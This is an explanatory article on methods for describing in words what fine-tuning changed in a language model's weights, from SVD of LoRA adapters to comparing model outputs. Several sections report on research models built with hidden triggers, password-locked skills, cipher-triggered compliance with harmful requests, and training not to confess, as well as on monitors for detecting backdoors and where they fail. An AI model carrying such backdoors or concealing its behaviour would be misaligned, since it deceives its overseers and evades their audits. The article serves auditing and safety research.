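# Describing in words what fine-tuning changed in a language model's weights

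## What does it mean to describe a change in a model's weights?

Describing a weight change means stating in ordinary language what a language model learned when someone trained it further. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. To make a model for a new purpose, developers usually take an existing one, the *base model* (M), and train it again on a smaller dataset, such as court rulings or a company's past conversations with its customers. This second round of training, called *fine-tuning*, produces a *fine-tuned model* (M') with the same structure as M but different weights.

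The change, called the *weight diff* or ΔW, is easy to compute by subtracting each weight of M from the matching weight of M'. Adding ΔW to M recovers M' exactly, so the diff is a complete record of the change. But its entries have no labels, and there can be an enormous number of them. In *full-parameter fine-tuning*, which can change every weight, the diff has as many entries as the model has weights. Most attempts to describe such diffs in words date from October 2025 or later.

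### The shape of a weight diff

Most weights sit in matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes on the product Wx. The numbers in x and Wx are called *activations*. After fine-tuning, the matrix is W + ΔW, and the layer computes Wx + ΔWx. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat a change in weights as a change in activations. Because ΔWx depends on the input, a change in weights can alter the model's response to a few texts and leave its response to most others unchanged.

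For GPT-3, a full-parameter diff has about 175 billion entries. That cost led Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to a cheaper form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the *rank* of the adapter, usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant the user picks to set the strength of the update. The weight diff for this matrix is (α/r)BA. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to M when training begins.

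Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) writes BA as a sum of r simple pieces, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. A piece measures how far x points along the input direction and adds a proportional amount of the output direction to the result. A rank-1 diff adds only one such piece to a given matrix, while a rank-16 diff can add up to sixteen. Any matrix can be split into pairs of this kind, ordered by strength, and these *singular directions* are a common starting point for reading the numbers directly.

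A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, but a rank-1 update to it needs only 8,192 numbers, 4,096 each for B and A. A rank-16 update needs 131,072. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix. Files this small are easy to share, and these *LoRA adapters* can be attached to the base model or removed from it.

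Even a small adapter is hard to read. A model contains many such matrices, and a rank-1 adapter for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, holds about three million numbers. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-8 adapters that modify 252 matrices of the model Qwen3-8B and hold 21.8 million numbers each. The stored numbers are also not unique. As *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) points out, multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. Two adapter files can therefore look quite different and have exactly the same effect, so a description of the change should describe the product rather than B and A separately.

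Most research on describing diffs uses LoRA adapters, partly because training hundreds or thousands of them takes relatively little compute. The results may not fully carry over to full-parameter fine-tuning, which does not limit the rank of the weight change. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it is applied to all layers, but falls behind when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. Even when the two perform equally well in training, they may change the weights differently, so researchers still need to test whether a method that works on adapters also works on full-parameter changes.

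### Which two models

The two models compared are usually a base model and its fine-tune. The other common pair is two fine-tunes of the same base, such as last month's and this month's versions of a customer-service model. If their weights are W + ΔW₁ and W + ΔW₂, subtracting the first from the second cancels W and leaves ΔW₂ − ΔW₁, the difference between the two diffs. Hu and colleagues use the same arithmetic to switch a running model between tasks by subtracting one BA and adding another.

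The rank of this difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks, because the difference can be written as a single adapter by placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices, with the subtracted adapter's A matrix negated. For two rank-16 adapters, the rank is at most 32. The subtraction removes whatever the two diffs have in common, and a description has to say which model has each remaining trait.

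### A task with a known answer

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the standard statement of the problem, which it calls WeightDiffQA. A method receives a language model M, a fine-tuned version M', and a natural-language question about how the two differ, and must return a correct answer in natural language. Under this definition, understanding a diff means answering questions about it accurately, and understanding it comprehensively means being able to answer any question about it. The paper's experiments are much narrower. Each uses one fixed question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and diffs simple enough for one answer to cover them.

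Stating the problem this way is useful mainly because researchers can score the answers. When researchers study the insides of neural networks, they often propose an account of what some component does without knowing the right account to compare it with. With weight diffs, they can start from a known answer. Goel and colleagues choose a question and its answer, for instance that the model is a fan of Harry Potter. They instruct an off-the-shelf model to behave that way, collect its replies to a range of prompts, and fine-tune M on those replies. They then give the method being tested both models, but not the answer. Producing a diff from a description is easy, and WeightDiffQA is the inverse problem of recovering the description from the diff.

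A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a particular behaviour. The term is borrowed from biology, where it refers to animals such as fruit flies and mice. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned one to mention the NBA, the American basketball league, in its answers when the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise to reply like a normal assistant. The code is a *trigger*, a feature of the input that switches on a hidden behaviour. Anyone who tests this model without the code will probably notice nothing odd.

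Later collections are more varied. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 682 model organisms in eight categories. Some answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password, some add invented times to their replies on rare occasions, and some play down fire-safety risks. Their evaluations included AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models that have 14 concerning behaviours between them and were also trained not to confess.

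An answer key of this kind records what the builder meant to put in, but the model may learn less or more than that. The hidden topics in Goel and colleagues' models came out more weakly than planned. Even with the trigger present, one direct question often failed to reveal the topic. Shenoy and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit many flaws in an automatic grader. The model had also learned to exploit at least one flaw without being directly trained to. A true description can therefore be marked wrong, which is one reason that testing whether a description is true takes more than comparing it with the builder's label.

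### Why the training data is not enough

Reading the fine-tuning dataset gives some idea of what a model learned, but the dataset is often unavailable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades major developers on disclosure, found them most opaque about data, as did its 2023 and 2024 editions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public offices, found that the makers of only 7 of 39 models fully document how they selected and prepared the data.

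Those figures concern models in general, many of them base models. Fine-tuned models may well be less well documented. *MÖVE* notes that a fine-tuned model can keep its base model's abilities but lose the documentation. Han and colleagues report that many shared LoRA adapters come with incomplete metadata or few training details. The weight file may then be the only reliable source of information. Even a disclosed dataset can be too large for anyone to read through.

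A deeper difficulty is that the training data does not determine what the model learns from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) studies an example of this, called *subliminal learning*, in open models. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now name the teacher's, although no animal appears in its training data.

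Whether the preference transfers depends heavily on the rank of the adapter. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the number lists, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full-parameter fine-tuning, animal preferences no longer transferred. The wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) also mattered. When the researchers left the prompt empty, the rank 32 student's share fell to 12.9%. Someone with the complete dataset would have seen only numbers, and could not have told which of these students would prefer wolves.

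Training data can also be designed to mislead. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. Part of the training data is harmless and the rest is encrypted, so someone who inspects only the data might find nothing wrong.

### Three things a description can be about

"What did fine-tuning change?" can be a question about the training data, the behaviour or the internal mechanism, and each has a different correct answer. In the experiments on animal preferences, the training data were three-digit numbers written by a model instructed to love cats. The resulting behaviour is that the fine-tuned model tends to name cats as its favourite animal, provided that the system prompt matches the one from training. As for the mechanism, Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the model's early layers at a single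 word, "Qwen", in the default system prompt. When they switched the adapter on at that word alone, most of the preference for cats remained.

| Object of the description | Typical question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What text did the model train on? | News stories about a dragon boat race in Vancouver |
| Behaviour | What does the model now do, and when? | Mentions the NBA after a certain code |
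| Internal mechanism | Which computation changed? | Early layers respond to one word in the system prompt |

Nearly all the methods that produce sentences describe the fine-tuning data or the model's behaviour rather than the mechanism. In *Model Diffing*, Dumas (2025) defines model diffing as the study of mechanistic changes introduced during fine-tuning. Its tools also help describe the data and the behaviour, since a changed activation can hint at a topic in the data or a habit of the model.

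Data and behaviour can be hard to separate. "What topic were you trained on?" seems to be a question about data, but in the NBA example the topic is also the behaviour. Swadha and colleagues distinguish the two by what the model was trained to write. They work with skill documents, which are short instructions for handling a class of tasks. A *recitation adapter* comes from training the model to reproduce such a document word for word. The weights then store the text, and recovering it is extraction. A *behavioural adapter* comes from training on answers that the document shaped, never on the document itself as a target. Recovering the document then means inferring the instructions from their effects, which is harder and, in their judgement, more common in practice.

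### Four routes and the access they need

One way to describe a weight change is to analyze the numbers directly, without running the language model. Han and colleagues feed the singular directions of an adapter to a small network that predicts attributes of the adapter's training data. They need neither the base model nor the training data, but their network outputs labels and scores. To get words, Swadha and colleagues also use the base model's output matrix, which links internal directions to vocabulary.

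Another approach is to run M and M' on the same texts and compare the results. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts one model's scores for every possible next token from the other's and collects the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely across many texts. This requires access to both models' next-token scores, while methods that compare activations require access to the models' internals. An investigator who can only chat with M' can still ask it questions and guess from its replies what changed. Goel and colleagues use this as the baseline for their own method.

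One can also train the model to report on its own changes. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues train an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its diff when both are attached. Shenoy and colleagues extend this method. To use this approach, the investigator must be able to run M' with an adapter attached, and must first have many fine-tunes of the same base with known descriptions. Goel and colleagues used 4,660 in their hidden-topic experiment.

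The remaining method uses a separate reader, a language model that takes the diff as input and answers questions about it. *LoRAcles* introduced these readers and trained them on up to 100,000 adapters. According to its documentation, one released reader, *LoRAcle*, needs the weight change and the base model but never runs the fine-tuned model.

| Route | Access to the models under study | Does M' run? | Preparation |
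|---|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | ΔW, sometimes parts of M | No | None, or a collection of labelled adapters |
| Compare the running models | Next-token scores or activations of M and M' | Yes | A set of texts to run |
| Train the model to report | Weights of M', derived from a known M | Yes | Many fine-tunes of M with known descriptions |
| Train a separate reader | ΔW and M | No | Many fine-tunes of M and questions about them |

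Computing ΔW by subtraction requires access to the base model M. A LoRA adapter is already a diff, so its owner needs M only to run it. A fully fine-tuned model comes as a single set of weights, so an outside investigator who lacks the exact base cannot compute ΔW.

Han and colleagues object to running M' because questioning every adapter in a large collection takes a lot of computation and the results depend on how the prompts are worded. Swadha and colleagues argue for running it. A diff affects the output only through the products ΔWx, so a reader that sees only the numbers has to learn, from a few thousand examples, to imitate a computation that the network can already do.

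## What can be read directly from the changed numbers?

To read a weight diff without running the model, researchers usually begin by splitting each changed matrix into its singular directions. The procedure, *singular value decomposition* (SVD), writes the matrix as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is an input direction, u is the output direction paired with it, and σ, the *singular value*, is the strength of the pair. All the directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

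### A worked case

Suppose fine-tuning changed a 2 by 2 matrix by

ΔW = [[3, 0], [4, 0]]

For an input (x₁, x₂), the change adds (3x₁, 4x₁) to the output. This is always a multiple of (3, 4), which has length 5 and points along (0.6, 0.8), so it equals 5 × x₁ × (0.6, 0.8). The diff therefore has one nonzero singular value, 5, with input direction (1, 0) and output direction (0.6, 0.8). For the input (2, 7), the change adds (6, 8), which doesn't depend on the 7. The change adds nothing for an input along (0, 1), so this matrix gives the same output for that input in the fine-tuned model as in the base model.

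The input directions thus show which inputs a change affects, and the output directions show what it adds. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the input directions in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* to find out what an image generator's adapter was made to draw when its uploader has not disclosed it. The squared size of the adapter's response to an input x is the sum of σ²(v·x)² over all the pairs, which takes little computation. They score candidate prompts by how well they line up with the adapter's strongest input directions, and repeatedly change the best ones to look for better ones. Generating pictures with and without the adapter is slow, so they do it only for a shortlist, and the prompt that wins serves as the description in words.

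### Two adapter files, one change

The worked example also shows how different adapter files can produce the same ΔW. If we leave out the constant α/r, a rank-1 adapter with B = (3, 4) as a column and A = (1, 0) as a row gives the matrix above. So does one with B = (6, 8) and A = (0.5, 0). A program that learns from the stored numbers may treat these as two different adapters.

SVD removes the ambiguity because it depends only on the product BA. Computing it from the full product would be slow, so Han and colleagues apply a QR decomposition to the thin matrices B and the transpose of A. This splits each into a matrix Q, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, and a small square matrix R, which records the lengths and overlaps of the original columns. Multiplying R from B by the transpose of R from A gives an r-by-r core matrix. Its singular values are those of ΔW, and multiplying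 its directions by the two Q matrices gives the full-sized directions of ΔW.

In the worked case, the core is a single number. In the first file, B has length 5 and A has length 1, so the core is 5 × 1 = 5. In the second, it is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Both files also give the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). In a timing test, the shortcut took 0.78 milliseconds, while SVD on the full product took 73 milliseconds. A small ambiguity remains because reversing the signs of u and v together leaves their product unchanged. Han and colleagues resolve it by always choosing the sign in the same way.

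### What a classifier can read from an adapter

Once every adapter has a standard form, a small network can learn to predict facts about it. In *W2T*, Han and colleagues give a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) one token for each pair of directions, then combine the tokens into a summary of the whole adapter. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues had earlier handled the ambiguity by designing networks whose predictions do not depend on how an adapter is split into B and A.

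Han and colleagues compared how well the two approaches and ordinary networks that take the raw B and A predict attributes of an adapter's training data. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which give the chance that the classifier ranks a random adapter with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data of the adapters | Han and colleagues | Putterman and colleagues | Best network on raw B and A |
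|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 89.6% | 89.5% | 60.7% |
| Photographs of birds | 73.7% | 69.8% | 50.4% |
| Texts labelled by emotion | 61.3% | 47.8% | 51.8% |

Handling the ambiguity clearly helps with the image models. When Han and colleagues fed the raw factors to their own network, its scores on faces also dropped close to those of ordinary networks. Results were poor on the most relevant case here, the emotion adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B. The best classifier's F1 score, which penalizes both false and missed labels, averaged 5.7% across emotions.

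Predicting the performance of a language model's adapter worked much better. For adapters trained with varied settings on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.32 percentage points on average. Putterman and colleagues estimated accuracy on a harder set, ARC-Challenge, more than 50,000 times faster than running the test. These predictors learn from adapters with known scores on the same task, so they are better suited to sorting a large collection than to investigating one unfamiliar adapter.

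Han and colleagues also reused the network trained on ARC-Easy accuracy to search a mixed pool for adapters made for a given task. On a ranking score where 100% is perfect, the network averaged 65.7%, while comparing raw weights averaged 35.7%. The network scored 99.1% on ARC-Challenge, whose questions resemble those it had learned from, but only 25.0% on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where comparing raw weights did better.

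These classifiers all choose from predetermined labels or scores, so they cannot report that an adapter promotes the NBA unless basketball is on the list. LoRAcles are meant to remove that limit by answering in free text.

### From output directions to words

Swadha and colleagues get keywords from skill adapters using the model's output matrix, called the *unembedding*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model multiplies this matrix by its final activations, which gives each token a score. An investigator can replace the activations with an output direction of ΔW and list the highest-scoring tokens. This technique is called the *logit lens*.

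Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations has three tokens with rows (0.6, 0.8) for "goal", (0, 1) for "match" and (−1, 0) for "tax". The output direction (0.6, 0.8) from the worked case then scores 1.0 for "goal", 0.8 for "match" and −0.6 for "tax". A reader might guess that the fine-tuning was about football. The lowest-scoring token also matters, because for an input with a negative first coordinate, the change pushes the opposite way and makes "tax" more likely.

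The calculation is direct only for matrices that add their output to the *residual stream*, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer and ends at the unembedding. Other matrices, such as those that determine which earlier words the model attends to, have outputs in different spaces. Later layers can also transform what a matrix adds to the residual stream before it reaches the unembedding. The result is a list of tokens that doesn't show when the change takes effect, so a person or another model has to turn it into a sentence.

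### Labelling a direction by the texts that activate it

Another way to name a direction is to see which texts produce activations that line up with it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for three chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, both of which write to the residual stream. Then they run a million chat transcripts through the fine-tuned model and measure how closely the activations at each token align with each direction. For each direction, GPT-5.1 receives the ten transcripts with the highest alignment and the ten with the lowest, and describes them in at most ten words. One label for a Qwen direction was "Chinese Midjourney image-prompt snippets ending on concrete visual characters", which refers to prompts for the image generator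 Midjourney.

Some of these labels led to correct predictions about behaviour. The word "emoji" appeared in 26 of Qwen's labels, but in only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's higher rate matches the labels, but there was no reason to expect from them that OLMo would use emojis about four times as often as Llama.

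OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the labels against it. About 0.1% of the sampled examples concerned Midjourney, and three of OLMo's directions had labels that mentioned it. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data, yet no label mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data can include a topic without changing what the model does, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour as the main check on a label. Their explanation is reasonable, but the missing labels could equally mean that the method overlooked a real change, and comparing the labels with the data cannot show which is right.

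The weights choose the directions in this method, but the words come from the transcripts. A behaviour that appears in none of the million transcripts gets no label, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they cannot discover a backdoor this way unless its trigger occurs among them. (A *backdoor* is a trigger that makes a model drop its safety rules.)

The monitor can still use the same directions to detect a trigger that arrives later. It records the highest and lowest alignment seen so far for each direction and flags any text outside that range. If the texts are all of the same kind, the nth one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false alarm rate should therefore be at most about 2t/n, which shrinks as the monitor processes more ordinary text.

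Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor in nine set-ups with backdoored models, some made with LoRA and some with full-parameter fine-tuning. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the other, it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats, and the monitor did much better in a rerun with different words. These are strong results for a method that starts with no examples of the trigger. An alarm shows only that a text activates the change in an unusual way, so an investigator must still work out what the change does.

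### The smallest diff still has hundreds of parts

A rank-1 adapter should be the easiest kind to read, since it has only one pair of directions per matrix. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained one for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 step-by-step solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On three tests of mathematics and science, the adapter achieved between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full-parameter fine-tuning.

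The adapter changes seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which makes 448 pairs of directions. At each token, every pair produces one number that measures how far the input lies along the input direction. For each pair, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages where that number was largest and had a language model name what they shared. One direction responds to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to reconsider a step, and another responds to single-letter variables in mathematics. But the language model rated only 22% of the directions as having one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons in the base model.

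Ward and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* to separate the mixed meanings. This network re-expresses the 448 numbers through a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% had one clear meaning. The features were clearer than the original numbers, but there were many more of them, and someone would still have to condense them into a statement of what the model learned.

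It is also uncertain whether the labels describe what the directions do. Ward and colleagues tried pushing the model's activations along these directions, but saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength. At that strength, the model tended to produce repeated expressions of doubt and go back over its earlier work, whatever the direction's label. They call the result inconclusive. The labels are therefore better evidence of when a direction is active than of how it affects the output.

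### Keeping only the strongest direction

SVD can also simplify a diff before anyone questions the model. In one AuditBench adapter, most of the matrices have one large singular value and several much smaller ones. Their *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is mostly between 1 and 2. (A matrix with singular values 5 and 1 has a stable rank of 26/25, or 1.04.) This pattern suggested that the strongest direction might contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones the effects of later training not to admit it.

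Researchers tested the idea by cutting every matrix in all 56 adapters down to its strongest pair of directions. They attached the reduced adapters to the base model and asked it 15 general questions that invited a confession. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour. The test counted as a success if any of the guesses was correct.

The success rate was between 85% and 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, it was between 18% and 38%, no better than simpler methods. Part of the gap is probably because removing the secrecy training cannot make a model confess to a behaviour it was never able to describe. Before any secrecy training, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%.

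AuditBench may also suit the method unusually well, because each of its models has exactly one hidden behaviour. A model outside AuditBench had learned to exploit 52 biases in the program that scored its answers during training. Cutting it to rank 1 revealed none of them. At rank 2, the ten guesses included three real biases, and rank 3 also gave three. So an investigator would have to decide how many directions to keep without knowing how many behaviours there are. No one has shown, either, that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the secrecy.

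### A language model reads raw weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues pasted a network's weights directly into a prompt, without decomposing them first. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that had learned to play a video game and asked it to name the game. Astra, which had no tools and could not run code, correctly answered Breakout with 99% confidence. It also recognized the networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, and named the shapes that three small image-generating networks draw.

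A much smaller model can do some of this. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a 17-gigabyte open model. It identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with stated confidence between 72% and 88%, after 46 to 65 minutes on each. The Freeway run had not finished when Willison published the results.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objects that these networks' weights reveal a lot about the games. Each input belongs to one cell of the game's grid and has a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke used three lines of code to measure how strongly the first layer weights each input and draw the result as a heatmap. The Breakout heatmap shows the agent's weights as a horizontal line at the bottom of the grid, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man heatmap shows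 the maze. Goedecke expects a person could name at least three of the four games from these pictures. The objection convincingly explains why Astra's mental arithmetic leads to an answer, though the arithmetic is still impressive.

Takehi and colleagues' best-known result comes from a different kind of task. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to get stuck in loops, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, argues that presenting this result alongside the game networks is misleading. Astra repaired Qwen by writing Python programs, and it could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It worked from raw numbers alone only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at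 “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the repair is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. Astra found the direction by comparing short texts with and without repetition.

In the experiment closest to describing a fine-tune, Astra had to identify which of two models was a sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M, one that flatters its users. It could analyze the weights with Python but could not run either model. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that all four attempts failed. Once Astra could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it was right on all three pairs, but random guessing would do as well one time in eight.

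The successes with raw weights involve whole small networks, and reading the diff of a large language model is much harder. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B holds about 150 times as many numbers as the Breakout network. The adapter's inputs are activations with no labels, and its effect depends on the base model's billions of weights.

### Why a large weight can mean little

The parts of a language model rarely have a single meaning. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and its role then depends on the text. One cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents more things than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In the three-token example, "goal" and "match" share most of a direction. Fine-tuning that makes "goal" more likely will also tend to make "match" more likely, even if nothing in the training data supports that change. Someone reading the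 weights sees both effects and cannot tell which one the training rewarded.

Researchers at Anthropic call connections of this kind *interference weights* when they are useless or harmful to the model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies them in artificial examples. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) measures them in a one-layer language model trained on ordinary text and code. That model represents a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens in only 256 dimensions.

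One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, where the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The researchers used the logit lens to see which tokens "IN" promotes directly. The top token was "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but it persists because other parts of the model outweigh its effect, so it does little damage.

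The researchers then ranked the connections by *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much each one changes the model's predictions on real text. "Utions" fell far down the list, with an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than the leaders', and "E" rose to second place. Across the whole model, both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of connections barely affected the quality of the predictions. Large weights are not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, as expected.

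This study examined a complete model rather than a weight diff, but singular values have a similar weakness. A singular value measures how strongly the diff responds to inputs along a given direction, regardless of how often such inputs occur. If nearly all the inputs in the worked case lay along (0, 1), the change with singular value 5 would have almost no effect on the model. A direction with a tenth of that strength could matter far more if it were active at every token.

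Measuring effectiveness requires text. Even for this tiny model, the researchers used about 537 million tokens from its training corpus. An investigator who has only a weight diff may not know what text to use. Measurements on ordinary text could also miss the most important change, because a backdoor's direction does nothing until the trigger appears. Without the trigger, it would look as irrelevant as the link from "IN" to "utions".

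## What can be learned by running both models and comparing them?

Running the models shows which parts of a weight diff matter on actual text, which can't be learned from the weights alone. The simplest comparison needs only the models' replies. An investigator gives M and M' the same prompts and looks for consistent differences in their answers. Researchers usually have a language model read the replies, because a person would easily miss a pattern that appears in a few percent of a thousand replies.

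### Proposing a difference, then testing it

The usual procedure comes from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method for describing how any two collections of text differ. One model, the *proposer*, is given five texts from each collection and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different samples produces 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is more positive". For each candidate, a second model, the *verifier*, compares 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and judges which text fits the description better. The candidates that most often pick out the group 1 text rank highest.

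The verifier judges each pair in both orders, once for whether the group 1 text fits the description better and once for whether the group 0 text does. The pair's score is ½(V₁ − V₀ + 1), where V₁ and V₀ are the two answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If both answers are yes, the pair scores ½, the same as a coin toss, so a description gains no advantage by suiting every text.

Zhong and colleagues tried the method on 54 sorting tasks for which people had already written descriptions. Without a verifier, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 came close to the human answer on 7% of the tasks. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%, and switching to the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. The verifier helps so much because a model that has seen only five texts from each side readily describes a difference that doesn't hold for the rest of the texts.

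If the two collections are the replies of M and M', the winning description describes what fine-tuning changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a stricter version for this purpose. They group the prompts by topic, and for each topic a language model reads 20 pairs of replies and proposes one difference. Another model then scores how well a reply to a new prompt matches the proposal, without being told which model wrote the reply. They keep a proposal only if the scores separate the two models' replies better than chance would explain. Because they test many proposals at once, they apply a statistical correction that keeps the expected share of false proposals among those kept to about 5%.

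To check the method against known answers, researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. In every run, the method identified the persona from prompts about unrelated topics. On average, the persona showed up in 65% of those topics. These personas came from prompts, though, and a persona that affects every reply is easier to find than most effects of fine-tuning.

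The tests on real changes to weights are more informative. In one, Pope and colleagues used an editing technique to alter ten facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A standard personality test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. Comparing full replies showed that the edited model's replies kept drifting to Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts had Tirana, the capital of Albania, as its answer, so the drift looks like a side effect of the edits.

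To survive, a proposal has to help tell the two models apart, and a long sentence that lists several differences can do that even if one of them is wrong.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) separately measure the *frequency* and *accuracy* of a described behaviour, which a single score tends to mix up. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears in either model's reply. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, the description points to the right model. They compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using 1,000 prompts from real users to find differences and 500 others to test them. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. The method also detected that the fine-tuned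 model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

The same procedure works on models whose weights are secret. It found undocumented formatting changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

### Behaviour that no prompt elicits

If a behaviour appears on a fraction f of prompts, the chance that it appears on none of n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand prompts, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a single occurrence would hardly count as a pattern. Ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger for Goel and colleagues' NBA model, so f is practically zero in any collection of them, and the replies contain no difference for even a good proposer to describe.

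Comparing the two models can miss a behaviour even when no secret code hides it. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. Their method missed the assumption, as did a rival method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find differences. Both correctly detected that the replies had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but this was a side effect. The researchers then rechecked the replies and found that few prompts gave the model any reason to refer to the user's gender, and that it rarely did so even on those prompts.

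The choice of prompts can determine whether a comparison finds any differences. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They confirmed none of the proposed differences using prompts on 135 topics about personality and values, but confirmed about ten using 50 groups of prompts that ask for facts about named people and things. The confirmed differences were that the fine-tuned model left blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual mistakes.

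Another option is to search for the inputs on which two models disagree instead of hoping that a sample includes them. Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, do this for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Their method, SLED, has four steps:

1. It starts from random inputs.
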